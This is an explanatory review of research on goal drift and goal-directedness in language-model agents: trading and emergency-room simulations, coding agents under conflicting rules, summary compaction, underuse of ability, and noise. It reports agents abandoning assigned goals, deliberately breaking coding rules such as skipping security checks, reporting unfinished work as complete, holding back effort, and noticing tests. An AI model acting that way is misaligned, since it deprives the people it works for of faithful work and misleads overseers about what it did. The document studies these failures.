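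Agents were generally worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's action score stayed near zero while its inaction score rose with the length of the first phase. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble in the hardest variation, which combined 64 quarters of profit-seeking with later pressure. The conference version of *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) gives Sonnet's inaction score there as 0.72 out of a maximum of 1, but also describes this drift as minimal, which is hard to accept.

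Each model produced only one first phase, and all 20 runs in each condition continued from it. These runs are better evidence of how consistently drift follows from that history than of how often a model would produce a similar one.

After each goal-switching run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the answers, and the researchers checked some classifications by hand. Models with more measured drift generally stated a drifted goal more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated one, while GPT-4o-mini did in a large majority of its runs under pressure. The drifted answers almost always combined the two goals when there was no pressure, but under pressure every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes named profit alone.

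The agents that drifted more did not always misstate their goal more often. After first phases of 32 and 64 quarters without pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but misstated its goal less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the right goal even in the runs where its inaction score averaged 0.72. In one GPT-4o run, answering the question about its goal seems to have helped. The agent restated its emissions goal and then listed two of its high emitters for immediate sale, as one would expect if it had lost track of the goal before being asked.

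### Distance, imitation and reasoning

A longer first phase puts more text between the instructions and the agent's later decisions. It also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing profit, and perhaps less reason to think about emissions. Arike and colleagues tested these explanations with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the setup to see whether the effect remains. The first phases in these experiments lasted up to 32 quarters.

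To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). The instructions were still as far back, but the agent had no record of earlier trades. Under pressure, drift was much lower than in the original experiment, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score. Drift also rose only slightly as the message got longer, so distance alone seems to explain little of it.

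One experiment tested whether agents drift by imitating their own history. It kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that only copied its history would keep producing nonsense, fail to use its tools and receive the maximum drift score. Drift increased as the agents saw more nonsense replies, and agents that had drifted more in the original experiment also tended to drift more in this one.

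Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. For each model, they compared drift in the nonsense experiment with drift in the original experiment at five lengths of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no usable correlation. For the other models, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89 and were generally higher than those for the repeated token. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for GPT-4o's inaction score was slightly above that threshold, at 0.89, and GPT-4o-mini's was slightly below it, at 0.876.

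The correlations would be weak evidence even if they were significant, because two scores that both rise with the length of the first phase will be correlated even if they rise for different reasons. Repeating nonsense may also be a different kind of failure from continuing a sensible investment strategy after its purpose has ended.

To test whether reasoning about the goal affects drift, the researchers swapped histories between the most and least drift-prone models. GPT-4o-mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong investments for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and a large gap between the models remained. The swap also changed the trades along with the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the models were influenced by the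 reasoning or copied the pattern of trades.

Another test provides clearer evidence that the history matters. Without applying any pressure, the researchers let an agent finish the first phase, then cleared everything but the instructions from its context and left its portfolio unchanged. Drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase, so the larger and more complicated portfolio was not the cause. The result also suggests that the agent had not adopted profit as a lasting goal. Any influence the instrumental goal had gained came from the text in the agent's context.

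If agents imitate their own past actions, they can also look more committed to a goal than they are. An agent under pressure that starts with the right trades can keep making them by repeating itself. Arike and colleagues suggest that this is why strong wording nearly eliminated drift under pressure but not after a change of goal, which requires the agent to act very differently than before.

### Newer models and inherited drift

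Menon and colleagues ran the simulation again with several models from 2025. They scored each quarter by the agent's current position:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Here S is the money in shares that fit the goal, M is the money in shares that don't, and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the fraction of its money in shares that don't fit the goal, so the portfolio in the worked example would again score about 0.56. Under this measure, an agent that corrects its mistakes can bring its score back to zero.

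The newer models resisted pressure in 30-quarter runs with profit as the goal. Their instructions were even more explicit than the original strong statement, so this result doesn't show how they would respond to a goal stated once in plain words.

The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The instructions still called for profit, and the new model continued for 10 quarters as though the earlier trades were its own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In one run, Qwen3-235B said a renewable-energy holding reinforced the fund's commitment to sustainability. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually named the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

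All of these takeovers continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might produce more or less inherited drift. Still, the result suggests that an agent's resistance to pressure depends partly on whether the earlier steps stayed on goal. This could matter when a cheap model begins a job and a more capable one finishes it.

Goal switching was also harder for the newer models than pressure alone. In these runs, the agent first minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to maximise profit. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, the newer models consistently detected the end of the first phase. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more in the 32-quarter runs. In other runs, the models took over GPT-4o-mini's history 10 quarters after a 32-quarter first phase. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within the next 10 quarters.

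In another experiment, which Menon and colleagues call goal reversal, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited the original instructions to say that its goal was to minimise emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The OpenAI and Gemini models reliably switched to minimising emissions, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. In one run, the reasoning version wrote that it had been doing the opposite of what its instructions required.

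Menon and colleagues designed this test because models might be especially influenced by their own writing. The results fit that idea for two models, but the test didn't compare a model's own history with an equivalent history from another model. The agents that failed might also have missed the edit, in which case their failure wouldn't show a weak commitment to the new goal.

### Does keeping old shares show weak motivation?

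The newer models often made the same mistake as the older ones. After taking over GPT-4o-mini's 32-quarter history, most put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. Qwen3-235B wrote that it had no explicit orders to sell, so the instruction may have been unclear.

Unclear instructions probably caused the drift in some cases. An extra line about existing investments made GPT-5-mini keep consistently to the goal, but it had little effect on most other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it. The line also permits sales more clearly than it requires them, since it says the agent "can" sell investments that are no longer the best choice.

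Unclear wording can't fully explain the drift. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, agents more often failed to sell as the first phase grew longer, although the wording stayed the same. The instructions also told agents directly to sell high emitters after the switch, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an inaction score of 0.72 after the longest first phase under pressure.

A generally weak goal doesn't explain this behavior well either. Because the forecasts already account for trading fees, moving $1 million from a slow-growing share to a fast-growing one gains as much as choosing the fast-growing share over the slow-growing one for a new $1 million. In the simple model of choice, wg is about the same in both cases, so an agent that gave profit too little weight should misdirect new money too, but these agents mostly invested new money correctly. A better explanation is that c, the value of the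 alternative, is higher for old shares, because keeping them requires no action and matches what the agent has done before.

The two explanations can also work together. An agent that sees 32 quarters in which nobody sold a share might reasonably take permission to sell to mean that selling is optional. To detect this, an experiment would have to vary the instruction and the length of the history together, not one at a time.

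### Obeying instructions and resisting drift

Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over later user messages. If drift came from giving later messages too much weight, the models that best respect this hierarchy should drift least. Menon and colleagues tested this by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt, then ordering the agent in a user message to minimise emissions, with no other pressure. They counted a run as obedient if average drift from profit stayed below 0.2 over 10 quarters.

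| Model | Kept the system goal despite the user's order | Drift after its own 32-quarter first phase | Adopted the edited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In every run | Low | Reliably |
| GPT-5-mini | In every run | Low | Reliably |
| Qwen3-235B | Third best | Notable | Consistently failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Rarely | Low | Reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Rarely | Notable | Consistently failed |
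| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | More often than standard | Notable | Usually |

Models that obeyed the system prompt were not reliably better at resisting drift. Qwen3-235B was relatively obedient but drifted in several settings, while the Gemini models followed the user's order over the system prompt but managed their own goal switches well.

This may be because the tests involve different conflicts. The hierarchy test contains two explicit orders, and the later one can look like a legitimate update. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that its goal had changed and followed the user. The drift tests contain no contrary order, only complaints or a record of earlier trades. An agent could be strict about whose orders count and still continue whatever it has been doing. Menon and colleagues also suggest that some models were trying to help the user or had recognised they were being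 tested. With so few models, the tests could also have missed a moderate relationship between obeying the hierarchy and resisting drift.

### An emergency room

To test whether the results depended on share trading, Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent manages an emergency room queue. Its declared goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of medical need. The pressure comes from complaints, threats of bad publicity and reports that critical patients have died.

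The drift score is the number of wrongly ordered pairs divided by the largest number possible for that queue. With two insured and three uninsured patients, six pairs could be in the wrong order. If one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured patients and the other two are behind them, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A low score here means that the agent follows its instructions, not that it behaves well.

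Most newer models scored low under pressure, but standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes much more easily than they did in the hedge fund. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably.

Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The two simulations also differ in other ways. Patients leave the queue, so some earlier mistakes disappear without the agent correcting them, while a neglected share stays in the portfolio. In the goal-switching version, the instructions give a time for the change and the agent can see the clock. The results show that inherited drift depends on the setting, but with several differences and only five runs per experiment, they don't show which feature is responsible.

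### Coding instructions that conflict with trained values

In the hedge-fund experiments, the researchers could not tell whether agents drifted towards low emissions because they already preferred them. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) focused on this question in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, and in separate runs they gave the opposite rule. For example, one rule required the agent to export user records with names and other identifying details, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise the records.

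Each run had 12 coding requests in random order. In the runs with pressure, the code contained comments arguing against the rule. Some were friendly suggestions from a colleague, and others were reports that auditors had found a critical violation. The researchers ran every version 10 times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break rules that conflicted with privacy or security than rules that supported them. The clearest case was a rule to save time by skipping a security check. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke this rule in none of its runs at first and in all of them by the ninth request, with another model judging whether violations were intentional. But Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of 10 runs. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted in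 the opposite direction on privacy, giving up anonymisation when the code contained comments that it reduced accuracy.

Some violations that occurred without pressure appear to have been mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to follow a rule that required passwords in the code, but the judging model classified none of these violations as deliberate. Counting every violation as a change of goal would have exaggerated the drift.

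The comparison between opposite rules supports the idea that trained values act as competing incentives. It is weaker evidence about why violations increased during a run, because the number of hostile comments in the context grew along with the number of completed requests. A more charitable interpretation is that a comment announcing a new legal requirement might persuade an agent that its employer would no longer want it to follow the old rule. The agent would be making a mistake about authority that an attacker could exploit, but it could still be strongly committed to its employer's wishes.

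### When a summary replaces the history

Long jobs can exceed the amount of text a model can use well, so many agent systems periodically replace the context with a summary, a process called compaction. The agent pauses while a model writes the summary, then continues from it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine. Anthropic recommends compacting after roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex work, well before the context is full.

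An agent can lose a goal during compaction, when a summary replaces its earlier history. If the summary omits a restriction the user added halfway through a job, the agent continues without it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which found that user restrictions often don't survive compaction. In the paper's own tests, saving the full history to a file did not consistently improve on an ordinary summary written by the agent. A saved file helps only if the agent realises that something is missing and looks for it.

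A summary can also add a plan that nobody asked for. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 sets of instructions for writing these summaries and found that most call for decisions and next steps. The agent then can't tell a plan the summariser invented from an established fact. Pruning the summaries before the agent saw them made repeated runs more reliable in all four combinations of model and benchmark tested.

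*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's next actions when it had a summary, the full history or a shortened history, sampling 24 possible actions in each case for the same decision in the same task. Agents with summaries more often kept acting when they should have stopped. The summaries may have omitted information or distorted the account of progress, or the agents may have used the information poorly, and the experiments don't fully separate these causes. *CompactionRL* (2026) changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries and found that the agent's success depended on their quality.

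Summaries may also reduce some kinds of drift. When Arike and colleagues emptied an agent's context but kept its instructions, a longer first phase no longer increased drift. A summary that states the goal accurately and leaves out dozens of old trades might therefore help an agent change course, but only if it describes the old strategy as finished and not as the current plan.

### When a subgoal takes over

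An agent can drift even without pressure or a changed goal. It has to divide most long tasks into smaller ones, and one of these temporary subgoals can begin to dominate the whole task. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this "goal drift" in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. In one example, an agent needed to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search identified her, but it made three more searches about the same film. In another, a checking agent kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, so the other agents had to keep revising them.

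Each action can look reasonable by itself, since another search or check might find an error. To catch the problem early, Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch the agent and intervene. It first quickly estimates how much an intervention could affect the result, and reasons at length about what to do only when the estimate is high enough. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained model improved performance by 6.66 points on average while intervening less than once per task. An untrained version improved it by only 1.84 points and made a system of several agents perform worse.

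These gains show outside guidance can help, but they don't establish that subgoals had displaced the main goal. The guiding model may also supply better search ideas or notice facts the agent missed. An agent that keeps searching might not realise it already has enough information. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested a more direct remedy by storing an agent's plan outside the model. Removing that store raised the rate of abandoned plan steps from 0 to 1, but this was in two or three runs of one game, and no agent in the study completed a level.

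## Do agents use their full ability on the goals they are given?

An agent can stay on its declared goal throughout a task and still put little effort into it. For example, an agent asked to build the tallest tower it can with any two blocks from a set might measure each block once, stack the two that look tallest and stop. The tower's height alone doesn't show whether the agent did its best. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, addresses this by comparing a model's results with those its abilities would allow.

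### A score for ability put to use

The paper defines goal-directedness as

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Each term is an average score on the task. "Random" is the score of an agent that picks its actions at random, and "full use" is the best score that any policy with the same relevant abilities could get. A GD of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the agent can do.

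Suppose random towers built from some set of blocks average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and the agent would average 18 cm if it used its full ability. Then GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less able agent whose best possible average was 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

Nobody can observe the 18 cm, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the task into subtasks and testing the agent on each one alone. For the tower, the subtask is to work out the height of a single block. The agent can measure the block any number of times before reporting an answer, and the researchers record the error. A simulation then takes a real set of blocks, adds a recorded error to each height, stacks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and records the tower's true height. The full-use score is the average true height over 10,000 rounds.

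One round might use blocks of 9.2, 8.8, 8.5 and 5.5 cm, with measurement errors of +0.1, −0.5, +0.2 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are then 9.3, 8.3, 8.7 and 5.8 cm, so the simulation stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.7 cm, which is 0.3 cm less than the tallest possible tower. This shortfall reflects limited skill at measuring, so it lowers the full-use score and the agent loses no credit for it.

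### The block-building experiments

The researchers built four larger tasks from five subtasks.

| Task | What the agent must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
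| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement as above, then build it | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

Each measurement of a block's height had random noise of about 10%, and agents could take as many measurements as they wanted. When the task was to build two towers, the software replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes added a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

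In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four or five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length, but these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

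Most of the eight models used less than their full ability on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all of it, but even they appeared to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, though the gap was too small to be certain. Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness was lower.

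The shortfall was clearest in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model. Two simpler tests gave similar rankings. In one, the agent had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell down partway through building, and the agent could then rebuild it or give up. The ranking by tower height matched the ranking on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. The other test counted how many times a model chose to measure a single block. Only Gemini 1.5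 Flash was out of place, but a high count can be misleading because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

Encouragement had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and somewhat shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. They describe the encouraged model as still far from using its full ability. This is hard to reconcile with their uncertainty about whether the same model fell short on this task at all, unless most of the shortfall came from the runs with five blocks.

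### Is a low score a sign of weak motivation?

A low score means that an agent did worse on the whole task than its results on the subtasks predict. This gap can be attributed to low motivation only if the agent understood how the subtasks fit together. Otherwise, the cause could be poor planning, which the subtasks don't test. The transcripts mostly suggest that agents did understand, since models nearly always knew to measure first and then compare arrangements. But in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

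The score also relies on the assumption that the agent tries harder on the subtasks than on the whole task. If it holds back on both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and it could score 1, which indicates full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that full goal-directedness on one breakdown of a task doesn't establish full goal-directedness in general. They defend the assumption by pointing to their results. If it were false, they argue, the models would either have scored 1 or have done worse only because their context was longer.

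They tested the second possibility by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single context. The models generally did better than when given the whole task at once, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. The long context was therefore not the main problem. But prompting a model step by step also reminds it of each step and makes accuracy an explicit aim, so the improvement could come from clearer instructions.

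An agent could also measure less in the tower task without caring less about its goal, because extra measurements improve the result less there. Suppose it has to choose between blocks of 9.0 and 9.5 cm. It picks the shorter block about 35% of the time with one measurement of each, 22% with four, and 11% with ten. Since a mistake makes the tower only 0.5 cm shorter, going from one measurement each to four takes six more actions and adds less than 0.07 cm to the average tower. When the task is to report a height, the same extra measurements cut the typical error in half. In the simple model of choice from earlier, this means that measuring has a smaller g in the tower task.

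An agent can also save measurements by choosing which blocks to measure again. In one run of the simplest task with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, saw that two looked tallest, and measured only those two another three times each. It built the best possible tower with an average of 2.5 measurements per block. The measurement counts are therefore weaker evidence than the scores, which fell because most models didn't build the best tower.

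The instructions don't penalize measuring, so a model that stops early is responding to something the task didn't mention. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly, as in the earlier example of a penalty for length. If so, the same model might work much harder at a goal it can achieve with short answers.

All eight models are now old, and there seems to be no published replication with models from 2026. The closest recent work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, addresses a different question. It tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in mazes drawn as text. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs,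 and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent could handle the harder version, so inability probably doesn't explain this. The key seems to have attracted it for some other reason, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

### Stopping before the work is done

Taking one measurement and moving on is a mild case of stopping early. A more serious case is an agent that reports an unfinished job as complete. The output looks the same whether the agent couldn't do the missing part, preferred to stop, or believed nothing was missing. Average scores can also hide the problem. For example, Everitt and colleagues left out runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mainly with smaller models, so the smaller models' scores reflect only the runs they completed.

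*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, tried to separate these causes. It took replies that lacked something a good reply should contain and questioned 22 models about their own omissions in 120 tasks. When a model was given its own description of what was missing, it met the missing criterion only 53.2% of the time. Success at this point shows that the model already had the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have described the omission badly.

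The models explicitly endorsed the omission in 39.4% of cases where the reply lacked practical resources, 33.6% where it lacked attempts to calm the situation, and only 5.3% where it lacked compassion. They preferred their own reply to an alternative of similar length 92.8% of the time. Many of these models may have judged that a shorter or more cautious reply was right, in which case urging them to try harder would do little. They may also have been justifying whatever they had already written. A preference between finished replies can't explain why a model wrote its original one.

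An agent that believes its work is complete needs better standards or a checklist, but one that knows something is missing needs a stronger reason to continue. One way to tell them apart is to make the agent list any unfinished parts before it can submit. Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably have listed the repeat measurement, since it wrote that it ought to measure again.

### Knowing the better option and choosing another

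The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a model can work out and what it does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, by Thomas Schmied and colleagues, measured it with a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. The agent faces a row of buttons, each with an unknown average payoff, and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

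The upper confidence bound algorithm, a well-known method, scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the agent presses that button. An untried button has the largest bonus, so the agent tries every button before it starts pressing some more than others.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an openly released Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. In 87% of cases the model correctly identified the button with the highest value. But even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

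The greedy and correct choices can differ only while some buttons remain untried, so this gap is mainly a failure to try something new. The errors favoured one kind of choice, whereas random slips would have been spread over the other buttons. In a version with 10 buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried only about 65% of them in 50 presses. When the researchers had agents try every button at the start, the model did almost as well as the algorithm, so it could evidently use information about the buttons even though it tended not to collect it.

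A smaller model, with 2 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even when that action brought a low reward. With many repetitions in the context, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the larger model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from learning to predict text. Imitation of past actions may also contribute to drift, but it can't explain why the larger model kept making greedy choices.

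The researchers then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for payoffs earned after reasoning in writing. Both then earned more, and the smaller one tried more buttons. Adding one point of reward for each new button tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The smaller model's average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent also rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. These gains suggest that the models had lacked a disposition that training can supply. They are only indirect evidence that the gap narrowed, because the 87% and 21% figures come from the larger model.

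In a newer experiment, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of failure inside a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity its beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key. They then used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position.

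Their belief-action gap is how much less the chosen move is worth than the best move, given the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that the agent believes it is in position A and a 20% chance that it believes it is in position B. Moving up is worth 3 in A and nothing in B, while moving right is worth 1 in both. Moving up is therefore worth 2.4 on average, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.4. Uncertainty about position can't explain this gap, because the calculation already accounts for it.

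Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so reasoning did not make its estimated beliefs clearer. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to walk into it.

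The size of this gap depends on how well the researchers inferred the model's values. Before reasoning, their value model predicted only 29.2% of moves in positions it hadn't seen, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. After reasoning, it predicted 45.2%. They also estimated values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 could come from a change in those estimates.

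Another part of the experiment avoids this problem. The researchers forced the model to choose a direction at many points during its reasoning. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In half of the decisions, the preferred move stopped changing before about the halfway point. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning. So written reasoning strongly influenced what this model did, even though Gemma's correct calculations often did not.

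### Is this weakness of will?

Philosophers have long discussed a similar failure in people called akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who picks a dessert he judges to be less healthy. His choice isn't puzzling if he thinks the pleasure is worth it. He is weak-willed only if he judges that, all things considered, he should have the healthier one.

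By this standard, Gemma's greedy choices are doubtful cases of akrasia. The model calculated that one button had the highest value under an algorithm the researchers told it to use, but it may never have formed a view about which button was best overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is closer to akrasia, because it was about what the model itself should do. But one sentence in a transcript is weak evidence that the model had a settled judgement.

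*Principled Under Pressure* uses a better standard of comparison, the model's own judgement. It asks a model, as an outside observer, which action is right, and then puts the same model in that situation as the agent. Psychologists have studied how moral judgement relates to moral action in people for decades. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the gap between the two widens sharply when models act autonomously, and that some models that score well on tests of moral judgement act destructively when goals conflict or others apply pressure. Even so, a model might judge differently once it has the details of its own situation, in which case it would still be acting on its judgement.

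One explanation of human akrasia might also apply to trained models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Donald Davidson later suggested that akrasia is easiest to understand if the mind contains partly independent sub-systems. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* speculates that an AI might likewise have a planning part that training gradually strengthens, and older instincts that sometimes still override it. The small Gemma model's habit of copying frequent actions is consistent with this idea, but nobody has shown that its network contains two such parts.

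Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, proposes akrasia as a general framework for inconsistency and goal drift in AI agents. The paper's preliminary Akrasia Benchmark measures how often a model's immediate response contradicts a commitment it made earlier. The benchmark has four prompting conditions (baseline, synonym, temporal and temptation). Yang also suggests that small lapses might add up to instability in multi-agent systems, which observers could mistake for deliberate scheming.

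Comparing the four conditions could help explain why a model contradicts itself. If it does so equally often in all four, temptation isn't the cause, and changing the wording may be enough to change its answer. If contradictions rise only with temptation, and always towards the tempting option, a competing incentive is more likely. But a contradiction alone doesn't establish akrasia. The model could have changed its answer for a good reason, lost track of the commitment, or answered two differently worded questions without ever holding both views at once. A short workshop paper with a preliminary benchmark can't settle which of these happened, and calling a low rate of contradiction "self-control" overstates what was measured.

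Consistency between an agent's conclusions and its assessments of them is also a poor target for training, because training can produce it by making either one worse. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli describes an agent that correctly finds a software security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, without identifying an error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it. If the agent dropped the belief to remove the conflict, it would be wrong about the flaw.

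The same danger applies to the knowing-doing gap. Gemma could have closed its gap by pressing the buttons it had correctly identified, or by miscalculating the values so that they always favoured its greedy choice. The second way would have earned it no more than before. A test of self-control therefore has to measure results as well as consistency.

### Could the failures be noise?

The main rival explanation is that agents often fail because their behaviour is erratic, and not because they want something else or want the goal too little. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined this by having models attempt the same tasks many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

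error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 80 and 100 has an average squared error of 200, half from bias and half from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. On this view, a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would resemble the first model, while one that only made random mistakes would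 resemble the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per item. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same item. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

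In Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a minimum of a function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

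Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32. Averaging can help an agent answer questions, but not once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as selling shares or deleting a file.

These results make noise a plausible cause of failures on long tasks, but they don't show that length causes the noise. Attempts weren't assigned to be long or short, and a model may reason for longer because an attempt is already going badly. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whereas one would expect an increase if long reasoning itself were the problem.

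The measure also changes with a model's success rate. If a model fails a pass-or-fail test with probability q, its squared error is q, made up of q² from bias and q(1 − q) from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. A model whose failure rate drops from 60% to 20% goes from 0.4 to 0.8, even if its goals haven't changed. Over many tests, the score also depends on whether the model fails the same ones each time. A model that always fails the same half of the tests scores 0, while one that fails every test half the time scores 0.5. The METR data that Zhao discusses look more like the first case, because a model's attempts at a task mostly succeed or fail together. Differences in success rate can't easily explain the gap between the long and short attempts, which were about equally successful, but they complicate comparisons between weaker and stronger models.

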